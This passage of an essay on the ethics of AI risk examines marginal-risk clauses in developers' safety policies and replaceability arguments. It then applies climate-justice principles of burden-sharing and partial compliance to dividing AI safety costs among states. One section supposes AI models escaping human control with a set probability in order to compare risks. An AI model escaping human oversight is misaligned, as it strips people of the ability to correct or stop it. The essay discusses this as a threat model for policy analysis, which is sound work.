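A careful company has a further reason to stay if its presence lowers the risk that others create. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can start a "race to the top", because competitors copy its safety methods and practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Neither has measured which effect is larger.

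Even if the argument for staying is right, it does not justify lowering safeguards, because it depends on the company being safer than whoever would take its place, so that p is smaller than q. If the company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level, p equals q and the argument no longer gives it a reason to stay. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer preserves some of the difference between p and q, but "more protective" could mean only slightly more.

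### Problems with comparing against competitors

To use a marginal-risk clause properly, a company has to know that a competitor's model is dangerous, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably know this. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it would know even less about a competitor's model. Competitors may also keep some safeguards secret, and a company that would save money by judging them weak has an incentive to do so.

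Whether the total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. Harmful health advice, for example, does more damage the more people receive it, so a second careless chatbot adds victims even if the first was just as bad. For misuse, the argument holds only if criminals know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models instead of one. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely, because models with different strengths can complement each other.

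Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose ten companies each release one model a year, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk from the models already available. Every company can truthfully report a small increase, but after three years the yearly risk is about 3 points higher. Krueger adds that a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Instead of releasing one model that adds 0.2 points, it can release two successive models that add 0.1 each.

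The size of the reported risk therefore depends on whether a company uses the pre-AI or the post-AI baseline, the two that Alaga and Chen found in their review of developers' safety policies. In the example, the last company to release a model reports 0.1 points against the post-AI baseline and 3 points against the pre-AI one. The larger figure shows how dangerous the world has become, but it would be unfair to attribute all of that danger to this company, which could not remove all of it by withdrawing its model. The smaller figure shows roughly how much risk withdrawing the model would remove, but not the total.

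Companies could report both marginal and absolute risk. Anthropic already does this in part. One of its thresholds for biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each release. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. Absolute risk is harder to estimate, but for deciding whether the whole industry should continue, a rough estimate of the total is more useful than a precise estimate of one company's addition.

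The clauses can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in response to one another. If nine companies have strong safeguards and a tenth has weak ones, each of the nine can cite the tenth to justify lowering its safeguards towards that level. Once the nine have done so, each can also cite the other eight. Williams and Freund mention a related problem with Anthropic's old policy, which is that a company that may proceed only if its marginal risk is small has an incentive to argue that the risk is small even when it is not.

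One reply to Krueger's post was that nobody justifies building advanced AI by pointing to a small marginal risk, because people at these companies think their work improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that the post criticized the use of the concept in policy, not any one person's reasons. Both points are fair. The belief that a careful company improves the odds is a serious argument for having such a company, but the clauses apply when the company is about to become less careful.

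### A harm that is certain and a new chance of harm

Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, none of which protected him or her. Exposure at any two was enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that protection at its own site would have changed nothing, because exposure at the other four would still have caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each operator liable, setting aside the usual test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

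The replaceability argument gets the facts right here, but it is a poor excuse. The five mines made the worker ill together, and each contributed. Nor could any mine have been sure at the time that protecting the worker would make no difference. One mine's protection makes the difference if exactly one of the other four exposes the worker. If each of the four had a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of this was 25 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it was about 0.4 per cent. The argument comes close to excusing a mine only when the mine is almost certain that the others will fail to protect the worker, and even then the mine could have pressed for a rule covering all five.

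Now suppose that one AI model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and a second developer builds another with the same chance. If the two risks are independent, the total becomes 1.99 per cent. The second developer adds almost a full percentage point, so the replaceability argument is almost no excuse. Even a tenth developer with the same 1 per cent risk would add 0.91 points. Krueger makes the same point about laboratories that modify dangerous viruses. If poor security gives a laboratory a 1 per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic, the chance over a year is about 11 per cent. A second, equally careless laboratory raises the combined chance to about 21 per cent.

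Misuse of a capability that anyone can already download resembles the asbestos case, while loss of control is usually closer to the other case, so companies have reason not to apply a single clause to both. A competitor's weak safeguards against hacking may make a company's own safeguards less useful, but they do not make it safer to train a system that the company may fail to control. The main exception is a flaw that all the systems share, since one more system with that flaw may add little risk.

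### What remains for a small developer

A developer with a small share can seldom use the argument about a lone pause. It does not set the pace, so stopping would not leave the least careful companies to set it. In the racing model, a team far behind the leaders does not change the risk by leaving the race, while a team just behind the leader lowers it. The developer's customers would go to other companies, so any harm that grows with the number of users would mostly continue. If those companies were less careful, this would be a reason for the small developer to stay in business with its safeguards in place. But stopping would remove the chance that its own system gets out of control, and nobody would replace that risk.

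The argument works better for misuse. Suppose a small company releases a model that is worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. An expensive filter against hacking requests would probably achieve little, provided that criminals know about GLM-5.3 and can run it. The company could reasonably spend the money on some other safeguard. But the argument would not excuse omitting a filter against toxin design if the company's model were better at that than any freely available one.

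The excuse also does not cover the developer of the best open-weight model. Even if closed models reached the same ability months earlier, their makers can still monitor users, block requests and withdraw access. No open-weight model of equal ability is available yet, so the developer can only say that someone else will publish one soon. Publishing first still brings the danger forward by weeks or months.

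Marginal-risk clauses make a small developer's choices more important, because larger companies may relax their safeguards in response. Suppose a small developer releases a poorly protected model that adds 0.01 points of risk by itself. Five large companies then cite the release and relax their safeguards, each adding 0.02 points. Together they add 0.1 points, ten times as much as the release. The large companies are responsible for their own decisions, but a small developer that knows about the clauses can foresee their response.

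The argument also does not answer a proposal that everyone hold back together. Anthropic uses it to explain why it will not pause alone, but has also written, in a post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that an effective slowdown would probably be good. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say clearly whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Governments could ask the minister the same question. The minister may well be right that a data centre turned away by one country would go to another, since companies are unlikely to leave scarce chips unused. But if the neighbouring countries adopted the same rules, the investor could no longer avoid them by moving to one of those countries. Some countries might still refuse to join, and the minister could then still make the argument, but only about investment that would really move there.

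## Principles for a fair share

Governments that agreed on common rules would have to settle how much each state pays and what each may do. Negotiators can appeal to five principles. They can base burdens on how much an actor contributed to the problem, how much it can afford, or how much it gains from the risky activity. They can also set equal shares per person, or base shares on what each actor already does.

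Most of the arguments about these principles come from the climate debate. Henry Shue argues in *Global environment and international inequality* that several commonsense principles of fairness lead to the same conclusion about climate change, because the countries that did most of the damage are also the rich ones. Page (2008) replies in *Distributing the burdens of climate change* that the principles diverge more than people suppose. They diverge further for AI, since some large, rich economies have little frontier compute.

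### Contribution to the problem

Shue starts from the rule that people should clean up their own mess, which parents everywhere teach their children. Someone who gains from an activity and leaves the costs to others takes an unfair advantage of them. Under Shue's principle, those others may demand that the person later carry extra burdens at least as large as the advantage.

Rich countries object that they did not know about global warming when they industrialised. Shue answers that this confuses punishment with responsibility. It would be unfair to demand double damages from people who could not have known, but it is fair to expect them to repair the damage they caused. Rich countries also object that earlier generations did the damage. Shue replies that a child born in Belgium in 1975 still gains from Belgium's early industry, while a child born in Bangladesh that year does not. Neither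 objection helps AI developers much, because the heads of several leading companies have described the danger in public and most of the people who built the industry are alive.

Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, also objects that early emissions would have done fairly little damage if emissions had stopped around 1985, when the danger became widely known, and that most of the damage comes from adding later emissions, which people could have avoided. Miller contrasts this with ten travellers who hire one camel for all their luggage. The first traveller's bags do no harm alone, but everyone can predict that the camel will collapse by the ninth traveller's load, so all ten are responsible. AI developers are more like the travellers than the early emitters, because each knows that rivals will build on its results.

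No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no damage from one to repair yet. But developers are already imposing a risk, and under the contribution principle they can be charged for it now. This is close to the "polluter pays" rule, which Shue considers weaker because it only requires prices to include future costs. A tax on AI chips that funded safety research would work this way.

Page's counterexamples show that contribution cannot be the only principle. If climate change had natural causes, the contribution principle would assign nobody a share of the burden, and the victims would have to cope alone. Page also borrows a case from the philosopher Simon Caney, in which a poor country has historically emitted as much as the United Kingdom. The principle would assign both the same share. Something similar could happen with AI if a poor country hosted huge data centres for foreign companies.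 Its share would be large if governments counted chips by location and almost zero if they counted them by owner.

### Ability to pay

Shue's second principle is that when several parties all have to contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Suppose three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of their income, the two richer people can still live on what is left, but the poorest has only $600.

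Page points out that a country richer than others may still need everything it has to meet its own people's basic needs, so the duty should fall on countries with resources to spare. Page also asks us to imagine that a few rich countries caused climate change while other rich countries stayed clean. The ability-to-pay principle would charge both groups alike, which seems to ignore an important difference between them. Page suspects that the principle gets some of its appeal from the assumption that the rich also caused the problem. The thought experiment is close to the real situation in AI, where the European Union has a large economy and little compute.

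Caney's defence begins with someone who falls ill at a dinner table. The person next to them ought to help if they can, even though they did not cause the illness. Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, shares this intuition but doubts that it would persuade voters who think that states owe one another much less than individuals do. Kingston proposes a narrower principle that covers only goals states have already agreed to pursue together, and argues that it has stronger precedents in international law. The minister could use this version to work out how much the country owes after joining an agreement, but not to show that it must join. The broader version covers preventing any very bad outcome, so it would apply even to a country that refused to sign.

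According to Kingston, several philosophers give ability to pay a supporting role, using it to cover costs that no polluter can fairly bear, such as those of emissions by people who are now dead or who needed the energy to survive. AI would leave costs like these too, since it may be impossible to identify who is running copies of a dangerous open-weight model, and a company that released one may have gone bankrupt.

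### Benefit

Under the beneficiary principle, those who are able to pay should do so because their wealth came partly from the activity that caused the problem. Daniel Butt argued in 2007 that people can owe compensation for an injustice someone else committed if they gain from its automatic effects while the victims suffer from them. Miller applies a similar idea to nations, arguing that people who claim the advantages of being born in a developed society should also accept the burdens that came with them.

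Dividing responsibility for AI risk by benefit would include companies that a count of chips misses, such as the Taiwanese foundry and the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which earn money from frontier AI but own few AI chips. The principle is harder to apply to benefits that people did not seek. A patient whose tumour an AI system finds early benefits from the same technical progress, but few people would hold that patient responsible for the risks of the AI race.

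Butt's version also applies only where there is an injustice. If imposing a catastrophic risk on people without their consent is unjust even when no harm occurs, investors and suppliers may owe something now. If it becomes unjust only when the harm occurs, the principle applies too late, because a large enough catastrophe would leave no beneficiaries to hold responsible.

### Equal shares per person

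Philosophers developed this principle to divide permission to emit, not to divide costs. *Global egalitarianism and climate change* (McLaughlin, 2024) cites Peter Singer's *One World* (2002), among other works, for the view that equal shares of the atmosphere are close to self-evident. McLaughlin describes the reasoning behind many such claims in three steps: the use of a resource has a limit, each actor has a fair share within that limit, and an actor that exceeds its share has to bear at least part of the cost of the overuse.

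Miller distinguishes shallow from deep reasons for equality. If a few bottles of wine are left after a department party, the guests should divide them equally, because this is simple and nobody can complain of favouritism. Votes must be equal for a deeper reason, since giving some citizens fewer would deny their equal standing. Miller finds only shallow reasons for equal emissions. People's needs vary with their climate and whether their country has rivers for hydroelectric power. And if governments fix shares by population in a past year, to avoid rewarding population growth, people in growing countries end up with smaller shares. Miller thinks this should trouble anyone who believes in equality for deep reasons.

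Caney objects that justice concerns the whole package of goods a person has, so someone with a smaller share of the atmosphere could have more of something else. McLaughlin replies that we need to define a fair share of the atmosphere to say who has used too much. Without that definition, the claim that early industrial countries owe the rest of the world a debt loses much of its support.

### Existing use

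The last principle, which the climate literature calls "grandfathering", gives each actor permission in proportion to what it already does. Its closest classical precedent is John Locke's theory of property, in which people may take land from the common stock if "enough, and as good" remains for others. But Hickey (2023), in *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and "Pre-Institutional" Limits on Resource Appropriation*, follows a reading on which this phrase shows only that taking is harmless when there is plenty. Taking a scarce resource needs some other justification. A limited risk budget is scarce, so Locke's theory offers the leaders little support.

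The better argument is the practical one that the leaders have the most to give up and an agreement without them would achieve little. Starting points also matter in Miller's proposal, under which all countries above a poverty line bear the same cost per person, so heavy emitters may still emit more than others after the cuts. Critics call this a reward for past misbehaviour. Miller replies that the aim is to reach a safe total at a fair cost, and that he uses current emissions only to calculate what each country's cuts would cost.

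Grandfathering fails most clearly when someone has held back voluntarily. Suppose two equally capable companies consider training a very large model, and one goes ahead while the other waits for better safeguards. If governments then set allowances based on how much each company trained the previous year, the company that waited gets a smaller allowance. Companies that expected such a rule would also have a reason to train as much as possible before it took effect.

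### How much there is to divide

Someone also has to decide how much to spend in total. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates an answer for the United States. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, which makes it worth $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of income a year, if the spending removed the risk completely.

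The main case in Charles Jones's model assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk only from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. It is at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

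Charles Jones also gives a rough test for when to spend nothing. The test multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount would be zero. Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so the estimates are better evidence that the stakes justify large sums than that large sums would work.

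The model counts only people alive today and uses American figures. If it is right, the United States has reason to spend heavily even if nobody else does, like the great powers in Olson's "privileged group". Gilson (2026) reports that 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Charles Jones saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

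### Dividing 770 billion dollars

Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, India and the minister's country agree to spend 1 per cent of their combined GDP each year on preventing an AI catastrophe. This example is an illustration; Charles Jones did not calculate a total for several countries. The United States has a GDP of roughly $31 trillion and about 340 million people, China $20 trillion and 1.4 billion, the European Union $21 trillion and 450 million, India $4.4 trillion and 1.46 billion, and the minister's country $0.6 trillion and 10 million. Together they would spend about $770 billion a year. The figures for the minister's country are invented, and the example places it outside the European Union to avoid counting it twice.

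For compute, the example uses Epoch AI's figures of 72 per cent for the United States and 10 per cent for China, the 5 per cent that Europe 2031 assumes for Europe, and the minister's 1 per cent. India's 2 per cent is only an assumption. The five shares add up to 90 per cent, so the United States has 80 per cent of the five parties' compute. The table gives each bill in billions of dollars a year and, in brackets, as a percentage of the payer's GDP.

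| Payer | Contribution (compute) | Ability to pay (GDP) | Equal cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 616 (2.0%) | 310 (1.0%) | 72 (0.2%) |
| China | 86 (0.4%) | 200 (1.0%) | 295 (1.5%) |
| European Union | 43 (0.2%) | 210 (1.0%) | 95 (0.5%) |
| India | 17 (0.4%) | 44 (1.0%) | 307 (7.0%) |
| Minister's country | 8.6 (1.4%) | 6 (1.0%) | 2.1 (0.4%) |

Contribution is the most expensive of the three principles for the country, although the minister has argued that it did little to create the danger. Its share of the compute is small but still larger than its share of the five economies. The European Union has the opposite interest because it would pay about five times as much under ability to pay as under contribution.

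Equal costs per person would be hard to defend, because everyone would pay about $210, even in India, where the average income is about $3,000. Dividing permission to use compute equally per person, as in McLaughlin's three steps, has quite a different effect. The United States would be far above its fair share, with 80 per cent of the compute and 9 per cent of the people, and the minister's country would also be above its share, with 1.1 per cent of the compute and 0.3 per cent of the people. If these two countries paid the whole bill in proportion to their excess, the United States would owe about $761 billion and the minister's country $9 billion. China, the European Union and India would owe nothing.

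The details of a principle can matter as much as the choice between principles. Kingston notes that shares based on ability to pay depend heavily on how governments measure it. If the five parties exempted the first $5,000 of GDP per person to protect basic needs, India's bill would fall from $44 billion to zero and China's from $200 billion to about $163 billion, while the American bill would rise to $366 billion.

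Miller's principle of equal sacrifice also needs to be applied with care here. If India counts as a country with widespread poverty, the other four would each pay $350 per person, which is 0.4 per cent of GDP per person in the United States but about 2.5 per cent in China. Miller doubts that small cuts in expected growth hurt middle-income countries more than rich ones, because happiness seems to depend little on average income above a certain level. Chinese negotiators would probably disagree. Miller does allow for a sliding scale for countries only a little above the poverty line.

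### Combining the principles

Page concludes that a satisfactory approach has to combine contribution, ability to pay and benefit. Collins's *Distributing States' Duties* shows how to combine them in two steps, though for dividing a state's costs among its own members. It takes up Miller's idea, from a 2001 essay, that responsibility can arise from several kinds of connection. If a mountaineer is badly injured, perhaps the strongest member of the team should help, but if the injury is slight, it might fall to the mountaineer's closest friend. Whoever caused the accident also has a reason to help.

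Collins first divides the cost among these sources of duty by their importance, then divides each part among the people to whom that source applies. If wrongdoing matters twice as much as capacity, two thirds of the cost follows wrongdoing and one third follows capacity. States could use the same method. If contribution had twice the weight of ability to pay, the United States would owe about $514 billion, China $124 billion, the European Union $99 billion, India $26 billion and the minister's country $7.7 billion.

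Brooks objects in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* that Miller's theory can let states that caused suffering elsewhere escape the duty to remedy it. Splitting the cost reduces this problem, because a state that contributed to the suffering always pays something, even if another state is better able to help. But the method does not supply the weights, and the European Union would want contribution to count for more than the minister's country would.

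### Permission to create risk

Dividing permission to act is a different problem from dividing costs. Vanderheiden (2011), in *Globalizing Responsibility for Climate Change*, argues that limits on future emissions should be distributed fairly without regard to the past, while the cost of protecting people from climate damage should fall on those responsible for it. By analogy, governments would divide permission to develop AI without regard to who has raced ahead, and would charge each actor for harm according to its contribution.

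An equal right to create catastrophic risk makes much less sense than an equal right to emit carbon. Hickey describes the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gas safely as a valuable resource that nobody owns. Nothing absorbs the risk of an AI catastrophe, so even the smallest permitted amount is a chance of killing people. If the world accepted a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year, the expected toll would be 82 million deaths a year. An equal split among 8.2 billion people would permit each person to cause a hundredth of an expected death every year. It is hard to see why anyone would want this permission for its own sake.

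People want AI for the medicine, income and security it might bring. Miller similarly argues that, with emissions, people have a right to meet their basic needs, but not by whatever means they prefer. Some poor countries cannot meet those needs today without emitting carbon. Nobody needs to train a frontier model to meet them, though people may come to depend on what such models can do. Governments could therefore leave training to a few developers and share access to the models, the income from them and control over their use.

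There is also a practical reason to keep the number of developers small. A state with permission to train a tenth of a frontier model can do little with that share unless it can sell or pool it. If every state instead received permission to train a whole model, there would be far more developers and probably far more risk.

Late entrants can reply that this arrangement freezes the leaders' advantage. The leaders took what they wanted while there were no limits, and did not leave "enough, and as good" for anyone else. Miller describes developing countries making the same complaint about emissions. Locke thought inequality in land was acceptable if the landless were better off overall, and remarked that an English day labourer lived better than a king in America. Critics answer that the labourer had lost the independence that comes with owning land. A country that rents excellent foreign AI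 is similarly dependent, because it can lose access in a political dispute.

Miller argues that countries that develop later are owed a sufficient opportunity to develop rather than an equal opportunity to emit, because China and India are so populous that copying the West's path would bring disaster whatever other countries had done. For AI, a sufficient opportunity would have to include some protection against being cut off, such as guaranteed access or a vote on the rules.

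The late entrants' complaint is strongest against licences based on existing use, which would keep the present ranking in place. It is weaker against a ceiling on capability that applies to everyone, since developers a few months behind could catch up while the leaders waited. But more developers would then reach the ceiling, so the total risk could rise unless the ceiling was low enough that models below it were fairly safe. With a ceiling that low, there would be little permitted risk left to divide. The leaders might have to give up existing models, while late entrants would lose only the chance to build models that everyone else was also barred from building.

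### Whether to argue about fairness at all

Miller gives two practical reasons to look for fair principles. There is no world government to force states to comply, so states are unlikely to keep an agreement they think is unfair. Governments also have to persuade their citizens to accept the burden. Negotiators tend to choose whichever principle suits them, but having to state one rules out some proposals. Miller's example is "We do nothing, but everybody else does something", which is close to what the minister would like.

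Reciprocity also matters. Miller expects states to carry out a fair agreement if they can see others doing so, which requires monitoring as well as a formula for dividing responsibility. A state that accepts the protection without contributing to it would be asking others to do what it refuses to do itself.

Natalie Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, argues that research on global catastrophic risk has given too little attention to justice. Much of it has focused on accidents and malicious attacks by individuals or small groups, and less on who gains from a danger, who suffers from it and who pays to reduce it. Jones's main example is climate change. Rich governments, above all the United States, treated fairness as an obstacle and pressed all countries to cut emissions without offering poorer ones enough help. Poor countries refused, and about 30 years of disagreement followed.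 Jones wants governments to consider justice from the start when they address newer risks, including AI. Precautions can themselves harm the poor, as when rich countries encouraged ethanol fuel to cut emissions and food prices rose.

This history does not prove that fairness speeds agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 tried to be fair by setting binding limits only for industrialised countries. By Natalie Jones's own account, its rigid list of those countries soon looked outdated, as China's and Brazil's economies and emissions grew rapidly. The argument that fairness helps countries reach agreement is also weaker for AI than for climate, because the United States and China have more than four fifths of the compute and could achieve much through a deal between themselves, without anyone else's approval. They would still need other countries to control open-weight models, chip supplies and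 data centres that move abroad.

Money can go wherever it reduces the most risk even when the costs are divided fairly, because those who pay need not do the work. If the best safety researchers are in California and London, the European Union and China can pay for research there. Economists may object that reducing risk should come before fairness, and this objection has more force when paying abroad is politically impossible, since a fair formula could then produce five mediocre national programmes.

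The dispute over baselines is harder to settle. Under Miller's proposal, an independent body would have to estimate what each country would lose by complying, compared with a hypothetical future. An AI company could similarly claim that a six-month delay would cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody could verify the claim. Using compute shares requires deciding whether compute counts toward its owner or its user, and even using GDP requires deciding how much income to exempt.

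Governments could argue about fair shares for years while the risk grew, but they can start paying before they agree. GDP figures are already public, so the five parties could each begin by paying 1 per cent of GDP and correct the shares later, with refunds for those that had paid too much. This would fund the research in the meantime, and a country that expected a refund would have a reason to keep negotiating.

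## What is owed when others do less than their share

Governments could start paying before they agree on a formula, but some may never pay. In the example of five parties that each give 1 per cent of GDP, suppose the United States pulls out. Its $310 billion becomes slack, the part of a common task left undone because some actors do less than their fair share. If the other four cover it in proportion to their GDP, each pays about 1.67 per cent instead of 1, and the bill for the minister's country rises from $6 billion to $10 billion. The minister could fairly point out that the country has already done its part.

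Philosophers use the term partial compliance for situations in which some actors do less than their share. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, gives the example of states that agree on fishing quotas that would together preserve the stock. If some states overfish, the others have to decide whether to cut their own catch below the quota, keep to it, or start overfishing too.

### Murphy's limit and Singer's reply

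Liam Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, argues that a duty to do good for others should not become more demanding when fewer people comply with it. He calls this the compliance condition and builds a "cooperative principle of beneficence" on it, which requires each person to do as much good as possible but never to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied. Under this principle, the minister's country would owe $6 billion whatever the United States did, although it might have to spend the money differently, such as on research that the Americans had promised to fund.

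Murphy criticizes the principle that people must keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped someone else. Many philosophers find this absurdly demanding. According to *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory [Book Review]*, Murphy thinks the apparent absurdity comes from ignoring partial compliance. If ten people could end a famine by giving $100 each and nine refuse, the principle may require the tenth to give $1,000. Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that this is unfair to those who comply, and that the duty to help belongs to everyone together. But each person has an individual duty not to harm. So Murphy's limit might cap what the country pays for safety research, but it would not excuse the country from testing its own models.

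Peter Singer answered the complaint about fairness in a 1972 essay on famine, as *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) recounts. If everyone who could afford it gave £5, nobody would have to give more. But others are not giving, so a person who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering. On this view, how much a person must give depends on the need, and anyone able to help must make up what others fail to give.

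Finley tests the two views on a case in which two children are drowning in a pond and two bystanders could easily save one each. One bystander does nothing, and the other can save both children, but only barely. If Murphy's limit applied, the willing bystander would be allowed to save one child and let the other drown, which seems plainly wrong. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, in *Partial Compliance Theory*, imagine ten adults and ten children and suggest that the last adult's duty is the same whether the other nine walked away or a fallen tree blocked their path. A 2008 blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities*, applies the fairness argument to the child, who should not have to suffer for the first bystander's failure either and would suffer far more than the rescuer.

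Finley reads Murphy as keeping the limit even when the emergency is a child drowning in a pond. Kugelberg and Stemplowska report that Murphy may exempt some emergencies from the limit, but not recurring ones. Paying for AI safety resembles a recurring emergency because the payments are due every year. But a single failure could kill everyone, so the reason for exempting the pond rescue seems to apply here too.

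Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise two further difficulties. First, Murphy has to fix everyone's share at some moment, but the adults may reach the pond at different times, and any choice looks arbitrary. The same problem would arise as new AI companies and data centres appear. Second, if one adult saves all ten children without effort, the other nine clearly have no duty left, so their duties depend on what someone else does. If a person's share can shrink because someone else does more, it is hard to see why it can never grow because someone else does less.

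Murphy still has defenders. Naima Chahboun's *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) argues that three common objections to fair shares fail, and that fair shares show where the duty stops, which arguments for taking up slack tend to leave out.

### Who owes the missing part

Miller holds that only those who left the slack are responsible for it. If Bert steals Anne's money and runs away, Miller argues, it would be bizarre to make Charles compensate her. Miller also argues that non-compliers are moral agents, unlike fallen trees, and that shifting their burden to others ignores this. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that people routinely help crime victims without thinking the criminals any less responsible. They also note that in the pond case Miller denies only a duty of justice to help and accepts a humanitarian obligation.

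According to Stephanie Collins's *Filling Collective Duty Gaps*, Zofia Stemplowska explains the theft case differently. Stemplowska thinks Charles owes Anne nothing because Anne is not in grave need. People facing an AI catastrophe would be in grave need. The minister's country is also unlike Charles because its own citizens are among the possible victims. Stemplowska would divide the task again whenever somebody drops out, so if five of the ten adults leave the pond, each of the remaining five has to save two children. In the example of the five parties, dividing the task again gives the new rate of 1.67 per cent.

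Anja Karnein argues for a duty to take up slack by separating what rescuers owe one another from what they owe the people in danger. Suppose two bystanders could each save one of two drowning children, but the first bystander does nothing. He has treated the second bystander unfairly, but the child he left in the water did nothing unfair and still has a claim to be saved. Finley agrees and calls the first bystander's conduct "burden dumping", which wrongs both the child and the person who has to do the extra work. What each person could have done also matters. Suppose three children are drowning, and a strong swimmer who could easily save two of them does nothing while a weaker swimmer struggles and saves two. Only the strong swimmer has wronged the child who drowns.

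Finley also considers the excuse that helping would not have lightened anyone's load. Six children are drowning, and three equally good swimmers can each save up to three. If all of them helped, each would need to save only two, but one swimmer saves three and the others save none. Each idle swimmer can say that if they alone had joined in, the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Finley answers that each still shares the blame for the extra burden, because it would not have existed if both had cared enough to act. France and Spain could not use this excuse if Italy alone were left to rescue migrants in the Mediterranean, and neither could two middle powers that both stay out of a safety agreement.

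Karnein and Finley hold that non-compliers owe something to whoever covered for them. If the United States rejoined after three years, the minister's country could claim about $12 billion, since it had paid an extra $4 billion each year. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that non-compliers may owe compensation to anyone harmed by their failure. Nobody could collect either debt after human extinction, so an agreement would have to charge latecomers their arrears when they join.

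Collins considers a different gap, in which a group has caused harm but no member did enough wrong to owe a remedy. An official inquiry mainly blamed incompetent administrative procedures for the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand jet in Antarctica, which killed 257 people. Collins thinks that if the founders who designed those procedures were dead, present employees could fairly be expected to go without a pay rise to compensate the families, but not to become destitute. A rival airline would not owe this compensation, even if it were richer or had gained passengers from the crash. In AI, the equivalent would be a careful laboratory that has an accident and then goes bankrupt. Singer would ask any rich actor to help the victims, whereas Collins would look first to people connected with the laboratory.

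For Collins, the connection that matters is an exchange of commitments. Suppose Bert and Charles have committed to each other to put on free concerts, and Bert, despite taking care, drops a piano on Anne's foot and cannot pay the hospital bill. Charles now has a duty to help Anne, which he owes partly to Bert. The minister's country might likewise take on some of the cost of other members' accidents by joining the agreement. But the duty covers only harm caused by reasonable efforts towards the shared goal, so a member that recklessly broke the rules could not pass on its debts this way.

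Collins also doubts that there is any slack to take up among actors who have not organised themselves. An airline can have duties and divide them among its staff, but "the affluent" and "polluters" cannot act as a body, so they have no common duty to divide. AI developers and states are in much the same position until they set up an institution that can make decisions. Until then, Collins would ask whether an act would do enough good without demanding more of the actor than morality can require. This removes one of the minister's complaints, that the country is doing more than its share, because there are no shares yet.

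### Rewarding those who hold out

A duty to take up slack may also create more slack. If everyone knows that the conscientious will cover any shortfall, the less conscientious have a reason to leave one. Chahboun, in *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, compares the result to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Suppose a safety measure costs $8 billion and is worth $10 billion to each of two countries. If they split the cost, each gains a net $6 billion. If one pays alone, it gains $2 billion and the other gains $10 billion. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Each country does best if it makes itself unable to pay and announces this first, leaving the other to pay. If both make themselves unable to pay, the safety measure goes unfunded.

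Even a country that would lose by contributing alone can be exploited in this way if others know that it feels obliged to contribute. Chahboun concludes that the duty can be carried out in fewer circumstances than its defenders assume, and questions whether it can be a duty of justice, because duties of justice depend on reciprocity.

Repayment would weaken the incentive to hold out. If the country that held out later had to pay its $4 billion plus a $1 billion penalty, it would end up with $5 billion instead of the $6 billion it would have gained by cooperating. But someone has to be able to enforce the debt, and no small country can force the United States to pay. Large states could press one another more effectively, so the European Union and China have a reason to make their support for such a fund depend partly on collecting unpaid contributions.

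### Non-compliance and the risk of extinction

When states fail to do their share, a theory of fairness may also have to cover outcomes it could otherwise ignore. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers of climate justice rarely discuss human extinction when climate protesters constantly do. McLaughlin answers that theories of climate justice start by setting a limit on warming, then divide the burden of staying below it. All the proposed limits are far stricter than "no extinction". One of the least demanding, Darrel Moellendorf's, rules out warming that would prolong global poverty. If everyone complied, the worst outcomes would never arise. But states have persistently failed to do their part, so McLaughlin thinks philosophers should reconsider leaving extinction out of their theories.

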